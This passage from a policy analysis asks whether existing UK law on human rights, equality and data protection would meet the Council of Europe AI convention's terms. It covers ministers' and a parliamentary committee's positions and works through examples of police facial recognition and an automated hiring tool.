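Relations with the United States might also have made ministers cautious, but this is speculation without evidence that the US government objected to ratification or that ministers feared it would. At the February hearing, the Labour peer Lord Rook mentioned rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its engagement with other countries. Narayan answered that the United States was a key ally, but that he had also visited South Korea and India and met ministers from Australia, France and Norway. Rook did not link the rumours to ratification,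 and the United States has signed the convention too, though under President Biden.

There is also little evidence linking the delay to the argument over leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. In the October 2024 exchange, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti said that at least one candidate for the Conservative leadership wanted to leave the Council of Europe. Clement-Jones presented the AI treaty as extending the human rights convention's protections "into the digital age". Neither suggested that the dispute was holding up ratification.

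Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights would not necessarily stop the UK from joining the AI treaty, which is open to countries such as Japan that have never belonged to the Convention. But the treaty would protect less in Britain, because Article 4 protects human rights obligations that a state already has, and the UK would have fewer of them.

### A new prime minister

A new prime minister took office in July 2026, and there is no sign that the government's position on ratification has changed. On 16 July a peer asked whether the new prime minister supported leaving most AI regulation to existing regulators. In a reply reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister discussed regulators' funding and technical support but did not give the prime minister's view.

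Four days later Narayan became Minister of State for AI, with a post in both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, and the right to attend Cabinet. In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights took his reappointment as a reason to think its evidence was still relevant. Narayan, who said in February that he saw no significant obstacles, now has more authority to complete the work.

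The government had two months to respond to the committee's report. By late November the deadline had passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group had joined other organisations and experts in writing to the prime minister and Narayan to complain about the lack of AI regulation based on human rights.

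## Would existing UK law and regulators meet the convention's terms?

For public bodies, existing law as written probably meets most of the convention's terms. Its clearest weakness is in decisions that an AI system influences but does not make alone, because UK data protection law reserves some of its strongest safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. For private companies, the answer depends largely on which option the UK declares under Article 3. Current law on discrimination and data protection might count as "other appropriate measures", but it would not meet some of the convention's detailed duties if the UK instead applied those to companies.

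### The sector-led approach

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 set out the UK's approach, giving existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. For example, the medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software and the financial regulator to credit scoring.

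These principles resemble the convention's own, but they have no statutory force, and a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue on the ground that a regulator neglected them. The case for compliance therefore rests mainly on older, general laws that also apply to AI.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public authorities, and private bodies carrying out public functions | Respect for rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as privacy and free expression | The courts, when a victim brings a claim |
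| Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies | No discrimination, including through a neutral-looking tool that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage | Courts, employment tribunals and the Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Public sector equality duty (part of the Equality Act) | Public authorities, and others exercising public functions | Due regard to equality when making decisions and policies | The courts and the same commission |
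| Data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Fair and transparent use, impact assessments for high-risk uses, and safeguards for automated decisions | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the courts |

The Equality Act mostly does not extend to Northern Ireland, which has its own discrimination laws and a separate equality duty for public bodies. Ministers would have to check those against the convention too before ratifying it for the whole UK.

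The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on significant decisions made about people solely by automated means. Previously, organisations could make such decisions only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. Tighter limits still apply to decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

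The UK also has the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests the most capable AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised its expertise but stressed that it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so the institute cannot count on seeing a new model before release or learning about incidents. Its work also has limited bearing on the convention, because testing whether a frontier model can hack a company network does not show whether a police camera misidentifies Black women or a hiring tool gives older applicants lower scores.

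### What became of the AI bill

The bill promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 had still not appeared by early December 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at that autumn's Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law (Breese, 2026). A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban on training.

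The government has considered narrower powers. In October it tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The bill had not passed by 30 November. That day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted an international agreement on AI safety. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed four "guardrails" for the agreement, including independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. Burnham plans to pursue them through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that dedicated domestic legislation would have to wait for this effort.

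On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law on frontier AI, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a report that officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

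Reynolds's worry has some merit for rules aimed at a few American developers, but much less for most of what the convention covers. An American company is unlikely to withdraw its models because a British council has to explain how it uses them.

The AI bill promised in 2024 might have done little to implement the treaty. Lord Vallance had said it would apply only to companies at the forefront of AI, so it probably would not have covered police forces or ordinary employers. A broader law would be more useful. Lord Holmes proposed a cross-sector AI bill, and another peer wanted a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on it first (Lords debate, 4 June 2026, transcript on Parallel Parliament).

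### The government's case

Ministers say the UK can implement the convention through existing laws. Baroness Lloyd explained this position most fully in a written answer of 9 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). She wrote that the UK "already complies with human rights obligations", including through the Human Rights Act, and that people can uphold their rights in court, where judges interpret those rights flexibly as technology changes. She said the government would implement the convention in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way", using this human rights framework and sector-led regulation.

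According to Westminster Brief, she added in the Lords on 23 June that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations and gives states broad discretion over how they implement it.

She was right about the text on both points. But the convention imposes new duties on governments even though it creates no new human rights. The Human Rights Act lets a victim sue when a public authority has breached their rights or is about to. It contains no general duty to assess an AI system's risks before use, keep records of the system or have an independent body oversee it. Those duties have to come from other laws, which neither answer identified. The Act also does not directly bind most private companies, although the convention requires the government to address the risks they create.

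### The committee's case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether existing law protects people well enough. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions before reporting on 14 September 2026. The committee acknowledged that many laws may already apply to AI, but called the overall legal landscape "patchy and confused".

The committee's main criticism, in its summary *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), was that UK law applies mainly when someone deploys a system. This leaves responsibility with the organisations that use AI, which often know less about it than the companies that designed it. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. People may also struggle to challenge a decision because they do not know that AI played a part in it.

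The committee wanted an AI bill that would:

- place heavier duties on higher-risk systems, and require prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights
- require due diligence from developers as well as users
- prohibit some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details
- create a single independent regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

Rijo reports that the proposed bans would extend to very powerful systems that could evade human control, and that the committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for the due diligence duties. The committee also wanted the bill to give full effect to the convention.

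Most of these proposals go beyond the treaty's minimum. The convention does not require prior approval or a single regulator, and it leaves each state to decide whether any use of AI should be banned. British law could therefore satisfy much of the treaty, as ministers say, and still protect people poorly, as the committee says. The criticisms most relevant to ratification concern transparency and remedies, because the convention sets requirements for both. Fragmentation also matters, because Article 26 requires a state with several oversight bodies to help them cooperate where practicable.

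The government missed its deadline of 14 November to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), the letter of complaint that Privacy International had joined, was published on 1 December. It asked for an AI bill that, among other things, "ratifies" the convention. Ministers, rather than bills, ratify treaties, but a bill could make any changes to the law that ratification requires.

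### Police facial recognition

Suppose a police force leases a live facial recognition system from a company. The system scans shoppers' faces and compares them with a watchlist, and an officer looks at each possible match before stopping anyone. The force would have to comply with the convention in full because it is a public authority.

The leading British case involved very similar facts. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff with software from the Japanese company NEC, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds:

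- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy lacked an adequate legal basis.
- The force's data protection impact assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not interfere with the right to privacy.
- The force had breached the public sector equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

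The court did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It also did not say that Parliament had to pass a facial recognition statute. Clearer published policies could set the missing limits on police discretion, and in 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition.

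Existing law comes closest to the treaty on risk assessment. Police must assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they start, and their equality duty continues while they use a system. NEC, the supplier, had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court said this might be understandable but did not release the force from its own duty, which it could not delegate. A force can therefore refuse to buy a system unless the supplier provides enough information to test it, and procurement guidance could make this standard practice. Forcing an unwilling supplier to disclose the information to a regulator might well need legislation. The convention does not clearly require such disclosure, because a state may leave assessment to the organisations that use a system.

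Under national guidance, police are expected to publicise live facial recognition deployments and put up signs, which should usually satisfy the treaty's notice requirement. Signs do not help when officers use the software to compare a still from a shop's CCTV with stored custody photographs. Secrecy may be justified during an investigation, but a person wrongly detained after such a search would later need to know that software had suggested the match.

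UK law is weaker on this point. If an officer has genuinely checked the match, the decision is not solely automated, and the special safeguards in data protection law do not apply. The convention's duty is wider and covers decisions that AI "substantially informed". The detained man could still request his personal data or obtain documents through a court case, though police can withhold some information to protect investigations. National guidance could tell officers to disclose the match and explain how to complain. Giving him a right he could enforce in every such case would require changing the law, though not necessarily passing a new AI act. The 2025 Act lets ministers define meaningful human involvement through regulations, with Parliament's approval.

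The Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the police inspectorate and the police complaints body each oversee part of police facial recognition. This arrangement could meet the convention's terms if the bodies have enough expertise and share their findings. Guidance and funding might achieve this, but giving one body the power to authorise or halt deployments would need a statute. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition. The consultation suggests that ministers saw room for improvement, but it does not prove that the existing rules fall below the treaty's minimum.

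**Remedy.** Bridges's case shows that a person can take a police force to court and win, but he had support from campaigners and knew the cameras were there. Someone who never learns about a match has the same legal rights but little chance to use them.

The position is less certain if the contractor also operates the cameras. The Human Rights Act binds private bodies only when they carry out public functions, and British courts have sometimes interpreted that term narrowly. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a private care home was not covered even though a council paid for the resident's place. Parliament later reversed that result for publicly arranged care. A police force would normally remain answerable for the operation, so any gap in the Act's coverage may be small. The gap could matter more where a contractor makes most of the decisions, because the convention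 applies to private actors working on a public authority's behalf.

### A private employer's hiring tool

A retailer might receive 2,000 applications for a management job, rank them with software, and have a recruiter read only the top 50. The retailer isn't acting for a public authority, so under the convention the UK would have to address the risks but could choose how. The Human Rights Act would not bind the retailer directly, though courts must interpret other legislation compatibly with human rights where they can.

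The Equality Act does bind the retailer. If the software disadvantaged women or disabled applicants without good justification, the retailer could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate and did not understand how the ranking worked. But the Act mainly provides a remedy after discrimination has occurred. The public sector equality duty does not generally apply to private employers, so no equivalent rule requires the retailer to check the tool for bias before using it.

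Data protection law partly fills this gap. The retailer would probably need to carry out an impact assessment, because the software profiles people in a way that can significantly affect them. The assessment should consider risks including discrimination, but the retailer would not have to publish it. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* called for mandatory bias assessments of high-risk systems, which would need legislation. If the UK instead chose "other appropriate measures", the existing assessment duty and clear guidance on how to test for bias might be enough.

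Whether applicants are entitled to notice and human review depends on how the recruiter handles the applications. The software has in effect rejected the 1,950 people whose applications no human read, so the safeguards for automated decisions should apply. Those applicants should be told about the decision and be able to have a person review it. If the recruiter instead skimmed all 2,000 applications with the scores beside them, the retailer could argue that a human was meaningfully involved. It would still have to explain how it used applicants' data, but if its argument succeeded, they would lose the special right to human intervention. The committee thought the law should be clearer on this, and that the "mere presence" of a human should not count as meaningful involvement.

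A rejected applicant could ask the Equality and Human Rights Commission or the ICO to act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned officials from both, and from the online safety regulator Ofcom, on 4 February 2026. The ICO has already audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools. It reported in 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and it made almost 300 recommendations. The audits are good evidence that an existing regulator can find problems without an AI act, but they depended on suppliers agreeing to take part.

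Remedies are the weakest part of the existing system. An employment tribunal can award compensation for discrimination, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the applicant has proved facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts can be very hard to obtain. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs with his employer. The Supreme Court confirmed that he had to prove such facts before Royal Mail had to explain its decisions, and he lost because he had too little evidence about the people who got the jobs. No AI was involved, but an applicant ranked low by software has the same problem, and may not know what the software measured.

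The submission on bias assessments also proposed a "reverse burden of proof" for algorithmic discrimination, requiring employers to show that their tools were fair. Only legislation could make that change. The convention does not specifically require it, and Article 14 ties remedies to a state's existing international obligations. Parliament could take a smaller step by requiring employers to give rejected applicants the main factors in an automated ranking, even if a recruiter had also looked at the ranking.

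The UK could therefore plausibly argue that its treatment of private employers counts as "other appropriate measures", especially if regulators issued firmer guidance and checked whether companies followed it. If the UK made the same unqualified declaration as Norway, it would have to show how rejected applicants could get enough information to contest a decision that AI had substantially informed, and existing law does not reliably give them that information.
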